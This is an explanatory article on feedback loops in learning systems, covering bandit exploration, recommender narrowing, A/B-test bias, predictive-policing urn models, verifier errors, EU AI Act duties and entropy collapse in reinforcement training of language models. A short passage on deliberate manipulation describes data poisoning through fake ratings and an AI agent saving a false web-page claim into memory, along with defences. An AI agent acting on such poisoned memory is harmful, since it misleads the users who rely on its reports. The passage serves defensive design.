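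With two options, they prove that its regret grows only like ln T if the users satisfy a condition called covariate diversity. There must be a constant λ₀ above zero such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. The last factor keeps only the users on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The smallest eigenvalue measures how widely their numbers spread in the direction where they spread least. So wherever the boundary lies, the users on each side must still vary in every direction.

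This is enough because the learner's own rule draws such a boundary. It picks A when X·(estimated β_A − estimated β_B) is positive. However wrong the estimates are, each option keeps receiving a minimum share of users, and those users differ enough for the learner to estimate all the weights. Suppose X measures how much a listener prefers fast music to slow, on a scale from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely. Then λ₀ is 1/6, and each song goes to half of the listeners even if the learner has confused which song suits which listeners. The bad results soon correct its estimates.

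The condition fails when an option can be better or worse for everybody. A model represents such general appeal by including a constant 1 among every user's numbers, and all users can then fall on the same side of a boundary. The greedy example with songs A and B is the extreme case, in which the constant is the only number. The theorem doesn't cover a music app, because real songs differ in general appeal and the app has far more than two. The proof also assumes that users arrive independently from a distribution that never changes.

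Without these conditions, a greedy learner can still succeed, and is more likely to when there is less noise, fewer options or more initial trials. The greedy method may often be good enough. Bastani and colleagues cite a study of 524 public datasets in which it beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. They propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploration, keeps checking whether each option's users are varied enough, and switches to an algorithm that explores if they aren't.

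*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for a greedy learner to succeed in a broad class of problems whose reward structure it knows. Roughly, the learner must be able to tell that a choice is wrong from its results. When this holds, almost any algorithm succeeds, so a greedy learner's success is due more to the easy problem than to its method. Having very many options can also help. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves near-optimal worst-case results for a greedy learner that works with a random subset of them.

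### When recommendations change the user

In a bandit problem, playing a song doesn't change how much people like it. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* drops that assumption and models one user whose interest in an item is a number μ, which gives a click probability of 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each time the system shows the item, μ rises by δ if the user clicks and falls by δ otherwise. With δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. At μ = 3, it rises by about 0.009. Interest that starts below zero tends to fall, and falls faster the lower it gets.

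The paper calls interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. It proves that interest moves permanently and without limit in one direction or the other if each change in interest is bounded, if high interest keeps rising on average and low interest keeps falling, and if the system shows the item infinitely often. Under those conditions, a recommender can only change how fast this happens.

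The simulations used 100 items, with five recommendations per step for 5,000 steps. Each item had a random δ between −0.01 and 0.01. When δ is negative, clicks lower interest and pull it back towards neutral, so interest could run away for only about half of the items. Random recommendations changed interests most slowly, followed by confidence bounds and then Thompson sampling. An "oracle" with access to the user's current interests was faster, and a system that always picked the items with the largest δ was by far the fastest. Except under random choice, recommendations soon narrowed to about five items. Good bandit methods therefore don't protect users from this narrowing, because they explore to find what a user will click, and the clicks then strengthen the interest.

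A little random noise in the oracle's scores sped up the process because it uncovered items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down. A bigger pool of items sped up the process in both all-knowing systems but slowed it in the ones that had to learn. With 10,000 items, the confidence-bound system took 2,000 of the 5,000 steps to show every item once, which it had to do before repeating any.

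A pool that keeps growing can prevent degeneration altogether, because the system can then limit how often it shows each item. In theory, the pool must grow at least in proportion to time, since otherwise some item has to appear infinitely often. In simulations of 10,000 steps, Thompson sampling needed this linear growth, with five new items added per step, the same number it showed. Random choice and confidence bounds avoided degeneration when the pool grew roughly as the square root of time, but interest still rose slowly under confidence bounds, so that method may only have delayed degeneration. The two all-knowing systems degenerated at every growth rate. The simulations used one synthetic user whose tastes changed by an assumed rule, and a real platform can't observe interest directly.

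### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

Platforms usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives the new system to some users and compares them with the rest. If both systems use the same catalogue and training data, only the exploring group experiences the downsides of exploration, but both groups benefit from what it finds. Suppose exploration lowers engagement by 1% in the exploring group, while its discoveries raise engagement by 3% in both groups. The test would show a 1% loss, although the exploring group's engagement is 2% higher than it would have been without exploration.

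*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan and colleagues, 2023) calls this distortion symbiosis bias and confirms it in a large live test. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment that increased the amount of recent content one group received. The other group also began to consume more recent content, even though its algorithm hadn't changed. The experiment assigned whole countries to each group to make it less likely that friends were passing the content on.

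The bias can even make the worse algorithm look better in a test. Li and colleagues prove that a greedy learner's regret stays below a constant, however long the test runs, if it shares data with an epsilon-greedy or confidence-bound learner. In our example, the confidence-bound learner would keep playing both songs and lose some successes by doing so, while the greedy learner would use the shared results to settle on B. The greedy learner would then look better, even though it loses at least 20,000 successes per million rounds when it runs alone, compared with about 250 for the confidence-bound learner. However, the test still ranks the two correctly if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. To detect a reversal, Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If overall results get worse, the test has probably ranked the algorithms in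 the wrong order.

### What live experiments found

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoided the leak on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only 5% of the videos, with a separate set for each arm. The percentages have to match, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would barely change it.

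One arm of the experiment used the normal recommender, and the other reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped being eligible for those slots once it had received a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the interactions it received after that.

| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of videos passing this level |
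|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The last rows are the most striking, because they show that exploration also found future hits.

To see how this affects users, Su and colleagues hid a random share of videos from each person for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the loss of discoverable videos, and the harm grew over time. They infer that adding discoverable videos would help, but warn that the benefit could level off. In a third experiment, which gives more direct evidence, they trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that didn't, then used both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model that had learned from exploration, and the difference kept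 growing over three months.

The team also tried a version of Thompson sampling that replaces each video's predicted score with a random draw, which varies more when the model is less certain. The number of videos passing 100 interactions rose by 5.3% and the number passing 1,000 rose by 5.7%, far less than with reserved slots. But the number of satisfied daily users increased during a six-week test, so this milder exploration did no visible short-term harm.

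*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google, describes a way to waste fewer recommendations. The exploration system doesn't show a new video to anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. If 50 of a video's first 100 viewers liked it, the rule skips people whose predicted chance of liking it is below about 40%. Exploration used 20% fewer impressions, yet the number of videos the main system could recommend rose by 10%. The same amount of exploration can therefore achieve quite different results depending on who sees the new videos.

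In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, the same team (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) also varied the amount of exploration per video, by predicting how much exposure each one needs before the main system will recommend it. Videos likely to succeed get just enough, and borderline ones get the maximum. Unpromising videos still get some exposure, in proportion to user feedback, in case the prediction is wrong. Without that exposure, the predictor could itself cause lock-in, because there would be no feedback to correct its mistakes.

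Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, rejected the split-catalogue design. According to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the design is too expensive across several products, measures user experience on only a fraction of the catalogue, and worsens that experience by making the catalogue smaller. Pinterest instead shows one group of users only content from before the experiment began. Everyone else also sees newer content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random from their catalogue to keep the two catalogues the same size.

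In 2025, access to new content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%. For successful sessions overall, the gain was 24% larger than a year earlier in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. Those two percentages describe growth in the gain, so a gain that rose from 2% to 2.48% would count as 24% larger. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of exploration, because it includes new items that would have found an audience without help.

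Pinterest tested components individually on the page that shows items related to one the user has chosen, which helps to separate their effects. An exploration bonus that shrinks as an item gets more impressions raised engagement with fresh content by 2.95%, and a more sophisticated bonus added 5.83%. Changes to the ranking model's inputs, such as descriptions of content that don't rely on past popularity, raised it by 5.57%, and changes to the model's structure raised it by 8.63%. Gudmundsson and colleagues argue that a model with less bias against new items needs less explicit exploration, which reduces the short-term loss of engagement. However, they launched only changes that met strict limits on lost engagement, so the figures don't show whether exploration that lost more engagement in the short term would have been worthwhile.

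## What if the system's own choices, errors or attackers shape its data?

Exploration gives a system data about neglected options, but the system can still misjudge them. It collects data fastest about the options it chooses most often, regardless of how good they are. A faulty check can also let wrong answers into the training data, and attackers can insert them deliberately. Designers therefore need ways to correct the data before the system learns from it.

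### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can decide where to patrol. Some of the records it learns from are residents' reports, but others exist only because an officer was there to see something. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that learns from officers' own discoveries.

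In the model, a town has two regions, A and B, and one officer. An urn contains one ball for every past crime record, labelled with its region. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the region on its label and put the ball back. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in region A and λ_B in region B, and each find adds a ball for that region. The other region gets no ball that day, however much crime it has. The goal is to give each region a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

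If the two crime rates are equal, this is the Pólya urn from earlier, except that on some days it adds nothing. The patrol split therefore settles at a random level, and the police never learn that the rates are equal.

Even a slight difference in rates makes the outcome more extreme. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right split of patrols is about 48 to 52. But each ball for B attracts new balls 10% faster than each ball for A, so the ratio of B balls to A balls grows without limit. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols approaches 100% with probability 1.

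This certainty applies only in the very long run. With rates this close, A's count grows on average like B's count to the power 10/11. Starting from 500 records each, B's share reaches 60% only once the urn holds about 72,000 records. B's share grows much faster when the rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, leaving fewer to dilute the new ones.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two regions of Oakland, California, using drug-crime records and estimates of drug use. The region with more records started with 609 balls and the other with 379, and 1% of the balls disappeared each round. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first region, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

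Residents' reports weaken the loop because, in the model, they arrive wherever the officer goes. Let w be the weight on officers' discoveries and 1 − w the weight on reports, and suppose both reflect the true crime rates. Region A's share of patrols, x, then settles where

x/(1 − x) = (λ_A/λ_B) × (1 − w + wx)/(1 − wx).

The table applies this to the two Oakland regions.

| Weight on officers' discoveries | Final share of patrols for the first region |
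|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Reports can't remove the bias completely, as Ensign and colleagues stress. But with equal weights the error here is only about three percentage points, so the severity of the loop depends heavily on which records the software uses.

Their correction discards a larger share of discoveries from the region that gets more patrols. After the officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball belongs to the other region. If 90% of patrols go to A, they keep 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's. If p is A's share of patrols, the chance of adding a record on a given day is p × λ_A × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p for B. Both contain p(1 − p), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates and the urn converges to the right split. If the data also include residents'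 reports, the police discount only the discoveries.

This correction doesn't require access to the software's internals. Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to the forecasting model behind the commercial product PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Patrol rates varied widely between runs without the filter, but with it they fluctuated around the right ratio, still with some noise.

The filter can't correct a record that is biased for some other reason. Suppose crime is equally common in both regions, but officers stop more people in A and so record twice as many offences per visit. The filter then sends two thirds of patrols to A. Relying on residents' reports may not help either. In simulations of Bogotá, forecasts based on victims' reports found too few hotspots in districts where people seldom report crime (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026, *A Comparative Simulation Study of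 the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*).

Recovery can also be very slow. If A already gets 99% of patrols and the officer finds crime on 10% of visits in either region, the filter adds only about one record every 500 days.

### Evidence from real patrols

Independent field evidence is scarce. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, attributes this to companies that haven't released their raw data.

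*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses the best-known field test, a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received at random either an algorithm's or a human analyst's map of twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's. But those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

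This result doesn't refute the urn model. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from arrests. The two methods also alternated at random from day to day, so any bias that built up in the records would have affected both. As Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't examine how patrols concentrate after long use. But the doubling of arrests suggests how a runaway could start if software learned from arrests. The Markup, in an investigation reposted by the AI Incident Database, also notes that PredPol's founders conducted this research themselves.

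Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the areas officers were told to patrol. The software kept computing forecasts based on the original crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare areas that officers received before the change with similar areas they would have received after it if the forecasts had not changed.

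Sending officers to an area reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. Reported traffic incidents seemed to rise, although the evidence is weaker. Patrols also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime.

The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols prevent robberies, an area produces fewer robbery records and the forecast sends officers elsewhere, but if patrols uncover traffic offences, the area produces more records and the forecast sends more patrols. The software in Jabri's study learned from crimes such as robbery, assault and vehicle theft, so its loop may have tended to correct itself. The model of Ensign and colleagues omits deterrence, so it is a better fit for offences that officers discover than for crimes that victims report. Neither field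 study followed a system for long enough to observe a runaway loop.

Abandoning predictive policing software wouldn't necessarily remove the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with high past crime. Both methods developed biased feedback loops. The software was more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in the earlier Oakland simulations.

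### Weighting data by the chance of selection

The filter that Ensign and colleagues propose discards 82% of discoveries if patrols are split 90 to 10 between two regions with equal crime rates. They mention an alternative from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which keeps every record but divides it by the probability of observing the region it came from. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability of selection. The earlier music app example used this method to correct its counts of likes.

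If the officer visits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 each day, and finds a crime on 30% of visits to either, the police can expect 24 records from A and 6 from B over 100 days. Weighting divides each count by the probability of a visit, which gives 30 for both.

Let p be the probability that the officer visits a region on a given day, and q the probability that the officer finds a crime on a visit. Each day's estimate of q is 1/p if the officer visits and finds a crime, and 0 otherwise. The first case has probability pq, so the average estimate is pq × 1/p = q. The estimate is therefore right on average for any p above zero, provided the system recorded p correctly.

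Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

pq × 1/p² − q² = q/p − q².

Averaging over n days divides this by n. As p approaches zero, q/p grows without limit. The table shows the effect over 1,000 days when q is 30%.

| Probability of a visit | Weight of each record | Standard error of the estimate | Chance of no records at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.3 points | almost 0 |
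| 10% | 10 | 5.4 points | almost 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 17 points | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 55 points | 74% |

In the last row, the police would estimate a crime rate of zero in about three quarters of runs. In the other runs, a single record is enough to give an estimate of 100%. The average over many runs is still 30%, but that doesn't help a police force, which has only one run.

The correction therefore needs exploration to work. If each region gets at least 5% of visits, no record counts more than twenty times, and the error shrinks steadily as data accumulate. If a region's probability falls like c/t, where t is the number of days so far, the variance of the average levels off near q/(2c), so the estimate never becomes exact. Exploration that shrinks at this rate can still be enough for a bandit learner that averages each option's own results.

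Weighting can't help if p is zero, as with the greedy learner that stopped playing song B. Software that ranks areas and picks only the top of the list has this problem. Jabri describes a system that sent officers to the 24 areas with the highest predicted risk in each district and shift, so an area ranked 25th had no chance of selection in that shift. To use the correction on officers' discoveries, a police force would have to choose some target areas at random and record the probabilities.

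Engineers can reduce the variance by capping the weights, but this brings back part of the original bias. If the officer visits a region with probability 1% and each record's weight is capped at 20, the average estimate is 0.01 × 0.3 × 20 = 6%, when the true figure is 30%. The cap makes the neglected region look safer than it is, so it keeps getting too few patrols.

### When the checker makes mistakes

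Weighting corrects for how often a system looks at an option, but not for false records. This limitation matters for systems that generate answers, check them and train on those that pass. The coverage guarantee in *NOVA* assumes a verifier that never accepts an invalid answer. Avestimehr and colleagues also calculate what happens when the verifier sometimes accepts invalid answers.

Suppose the system generates N candidates in a round. Each is valid and new with probability M, and invalid with probability U. The rest are valid answers that the archive already contains. The verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability r and an invalid one with probability δ, the false-positive rate. If the same new answer seldom appears twice in a round, the archive gains about NrM genuine discoveries and NδU errors. The share of errors among these additions is

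f = δU/(rM + δU).

To keep f at or below a tolerated level f*, we need δU(1 − f*) ≤ f*rM, and therefore

δ ≤ f*rM/((1 − f*)U).

Suppose the verifier accepts every valid answer (r = 1), half of all candidates are invalid (U = 0.5) and the designer tolerates a 10% error rate. If 1% of candidates are new and valid, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.1 × 0.01/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.22%.

| New valid candidates | Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Errors among additions if the rate stays at 0.22% |
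|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.022% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.0022% | 92% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, a verifier that used to be good enough starts to admit more errors than discoveries. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the number of candidates, N, cancels out of the formula. The archive may still look clean, since older, easier discoveries outnumber the recent errors. Sampling only the latest additions would reveal the problem, which an audit of the whole archive could miss.

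A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but it adds little if both miss the same kind of error. If an independent second check stops nine in ten of the remaining errors and wrongly rejects one in ten valid answers, δ falls to a tenth of its value while r falls only from 1 to 0.9. That almost compensates for a tenfold drop in new valid candidates.

An accepted error can also raise the false-positive rate, because retraining may favour answers that resemble those in the archive, including answers with the same flaw. Suppose one invalid proof in 500 has a flaw that the verifier always misses, and the verifier catches all other invalid proofs. The false-positive rate starts at 0.2%, just inside the limit in the table's first row. Then one flawed proof enters the archive, and retraining rewards every proof with that flaw. In the unanchored *NOVA* model with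 η = 1, the odds that an invalid proof has the flaw multiply by e, about 2.7, in each round. After five rounds, 23% of invalid proofs have it, so the false-positive rate is 23% even though the verifier hasn't changed.

An anchor limits this growth. With λ = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of at most 7.4, and the false-positive rate settles at about 1.5%. That is much better than 23%, but still about seven times the acceptable rate. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore treat anchoring and controlling errors as separate requirements.

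In the unanchored model, deleting the flawed proof later stops the reward, but the generator keeps the preference it has already learned. With an anchor at λ = 0.5, that preference, measured in log-odds, shrinks by a third each round. Without an anchor, a designer would need to return to a model from before the error or train against the flaw directly.

### Deliberate manipulation

Outsiders can also introduce errors on purpose, which is called data poisoning. A system that learns from its users is particularly exposed, because anyone who can rate or click on items, or write text that an AI agent stores, can influence its training data or memory.

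In the linear loop, a short burst of false ratings has permanent effects only if the gain is at least 1. A continuing campaign can do serious harm even at a lower gain, since a gain of 0.9 multiplies its effect by ten.

When past data accumulate, false data also have a larger effect the earlier they arrive. Suppose plays on a new music app follow the Pólya urn model, and each of two songs has one play. If someone adds ten false plays of song A, its expected final share rises from 50% to 92%. If each song already has 500 plays, the same ten false plays raise it only to 50.5%. New products and newly listed items therefore need the closest checks, although they have the least normal activity to compare with.

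Inverse-propensity weighting makes some of these attacks more effective. If an app shows a song to one visitor in a thousand, each reaction to that song counts a thousand times, whether genuine or fake. Capping the weights limits this influence but introduces bias, which designers have more reason to accept if they expect manipulation.

An agent's memory can create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent that saves notes for later tasks records a false statement from a web page. If it then relies on that note in a report, it may save the report too. The next search of its memory then finds two entries that agree, although both come from the same page. A designer can reduce this risk by storing the origin of every note, counting notes with a common origin only once, and keeping outside text separate from facts the agent has checked.

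An app can limit how much each account's ratings and plays count. Suppose 1,000 listeners play ten songs each, while 20 fake accounts play one song 500 times each. Half of all plays are fake. If the app counts at most ten plays per account, the fake share falls to about 2%. Attackers would need many more accounts to have the same effect, but the limit also undercounts the most enthusiastic genuine listeners.

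Filters that remove unusual data are riskier for exploration. When nearly everyone plays song A, a sudden rise in plays of song B could come from fake accounts or from a real change in taste. A filter that always rejects such a rise would block honest evidence along with manipulation, and could itself cause lock-in. A safer approach is to set the suspicious data aside and show B to some randomly chosen listeners with trusted accounts. If data used in an update turn out to be false, the designer can reverse the update using saved copies of earlier models and datasets.

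### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to design these systems so that "possibly biased outputs" don't affect later inputs, or affect them as little as possible. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. Paragraph 5 requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate, including measures to detect and respond to attacks.

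*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that paragraph 4 concerns unintended failures, while paragraph 5 concerns deliberate attacks. The duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in areas such as education, employment or law enforcement. The duties would not normally apply to a music recommender, even one with a strong feedback loop.

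Article 15 sets no maximum gain, minimum rate of exploration or test for lock-in. Because its wording focuses on biased outputs, it is unclear whether it covers a system that neglects good alternatives without being biased in the usual sense. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, which are late. Providers who follow officially approved standards are presumed to comply. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

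The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. A recital, or explanatory passage, on the AI Act Explorer website calls this monitoring key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. But it says the monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. Providers of policing software may therefore lack some records they need to detect a loop like the one in the urn model.

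The duties in Article 15 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing the delayed standards as one reason. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

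## Why do language models trained by reinforcement converge too early?

A learning system can converge too early even when its answers are checked without error. Developers teach language models to reason by having them practise on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Accuracy typically rises fast and then levels off. In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a plateau premature if a different algorithm could have reached a better result. They point to a scaling study in which two newer methods levelled off at higher accuracy than a popular older one. At least some plateaus therefore come from the training method rather than the limits of the model or its data.

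### How practice narrows a model

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO turns these rewards into "advantages" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with positive advantages and lowers it in answers with negative advantages.

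If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This procedure strengthens common habits more than rare ones, even when both work. Suppose a model uses method A in 30% of its answers to a question, uses method B in 10%, and guesses in the other 60%. Both methods always give the right answer, and the guesses are always wrong. In a softmax policy with one score per method, the average update to a score is proportional to how often the model uses that method, so A's score at first rises three times as fast as B's. By the time the model guesses in only 2% of its answers, it uses A in about 93% and B in about 5%. A was three times as common as B at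 the start and is now about 17 times as common.

The anchored target from the section on fixed references would have kept the ratio at 3 to 1, because both methods earn the same reward. The narrowing comes from the training process, not its goal. A real language model has no separate score for each method, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The narrowing does no harm until the model gets a question that only method B can solve. If the model tries B in one answer out of a hundred, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups. It can then go a long time without learning that B is worth keeping.

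### The entropy account

For a language model, entropy usually means the uncertainty about the next token, averaged over all the positions in its answers. It tends to fall sharply early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

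R = b − a e^H,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% when entropy is 0.5 and 38% when it is 0.1. It can't exceed 40%, the value at zero entropy. On this account, a model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it has none left to spend.

Cui and colleagues also worked out what makes entropy fall. Consider a model that chooses between two next words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Reinforcing the rare word once raises entropy nine times as much as reinforcing the common word lowers it, but the common word comes up nine times as often. If both words led to equally good answers, the two effects would cancel. Entropy falls when more likely words also tend to have higher advantages, which means that log-probability and advantage have a positive covariance. They found that this covariance was positive through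 most of training, as expected, since a model with some ability gives the better word a higher probability more often than not.

Their two remedies act on the tokens that contribute most. Both methods multiply how far a token's log-probability is above the average by how far its advantage is above the average. According to the summary in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Clip-Cov randomly picks a small sample of the tokens whose product falls in a high range and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the few tokens with the highest products, which slows their change without stopping it.

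An older remedy, asymmetric clipping, comes from *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO. Standard GRPO limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Once a token in a successful answer has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it more likely no longer improves the training objective. A token that starts at 1% therefore stops at about 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can reach 100%. DAPO sets the upper limit separately from the lower one and makes it looser, so that rare tokens can become more likely. It also requires every group to contain both right and wrong answers, so that every group contributes to training.

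*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the direction of the effect in experiments where removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it.

The *Recipe* for these methods in the documentation of verl, a training library, gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

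| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a looser upper limit | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

On a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the average gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points.

Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 60.8% of a standard set of 500 problems after 3,600 steps, but only 0.2% after 4,000, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every answer was wrong, most groups produced no advantages, and Clip-Cov, which only holds back reinforcement, had no tokens to act on in most updates.

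### Dividing credit between tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although a few decisions usually determine whether the answer is right. Two methods from 2026 assign credit more finely.

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) began *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* by testing how repeatable successes and failures are. They took right and wrong answers from Qwen3-8B-Base and made two fragments from each, cutting it off just before a passage where the model had been confident and just before one where it had been uncertain. The model then finished each fragment 64 times. The table shows how often the new endings were correct.

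| Original answer | Restarted at a confident passage | Restarted at an uncertain passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |

When a model reaches a correct answer through a point where it was uncertain, that success is harder to repeat and needs more reinforcement. Confident mistakes need a stronger penalty because they nearly always recur. But at the uncertain points in a wrong answer, the model had good alternatives, and penalising it there could remove them. The EAPO method therefore shifts credit within each answer, letting one token count at most four times as much as another.

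With Qwen3-4B-Base, EAPO reached an average accuracy of 31.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.5% for GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 50.4% to 61.3%. When Yeo and colleagues reversed both preferences, accuracy fell to 22.6%, below plain GRPO, so the direction of the shift matters. On two models already trained extensively in reasoning, EAPO beat GRPO by only one or two points.

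The second method comes from *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proves the cancellation between common and rare words for any number of options and describes how a fall in entropy causes further falls. As the model grows more certain, it produces fewer rare words, so the next batch contains fewer of them to reinforce. Stopping the decline then takes a stronger correction.

STARE regulates entropy by adjusting GRPO only when the average entropy of a batch is below 0.3. It then multiplies the advantages of the least probable tenth of the tokens in above-average answers by 1.1. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps with and without this correction. Accuracy kept improving to the end with the correction, but without it, entropy approached zero within 1,000 steps and accuracy stopped rising at about the same time.

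| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own GRPO baseline | 37.1% | 17.7% | 49.1% |
| STARE | 44.2% | 23.8% | 54.4% |

The correction can be very small. With the thermostat switched off, a factor of 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and a factor of 2 made it grow out of control. Without the thermostat, entropy also settled too high, and the model explored so much that it learned less.

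### Does lost entropy cause the plateau?

So far, the evidence fits the idea that models stop improving because they run out of entropy. But entropy also falls when a model learns the right answers and becomes confident in them, so the loss of entropy and the end of improvement could occur together without one causing the other.

Jia and colleagues tested this with three training runs of Qwen3-8B. One used plain GRPO throughout. The other two added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one in the training objective and one in the reward, then switched to plain GRPO for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy while they lasted. The runs with a bonus lagged in accuracy at first, and after the switch all three runs converged to about the same level.

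This shows that temporarily adding entropy doesn't lead to a higher plateau later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show a lasting increase would fail. The bonus also applied to all tokens, whereas STARE concentrates on a few. With one run per setting, the test could have missed a small benefit.

They raise a second doubt about the link between entropy and accuracy. The link looks strong when researchers average many runs, as Cui and colleagues did with 11 and Jia and colleagues with 12. But averaging hides how much entropy curves differ between individual training methods.

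### The sharpness factor

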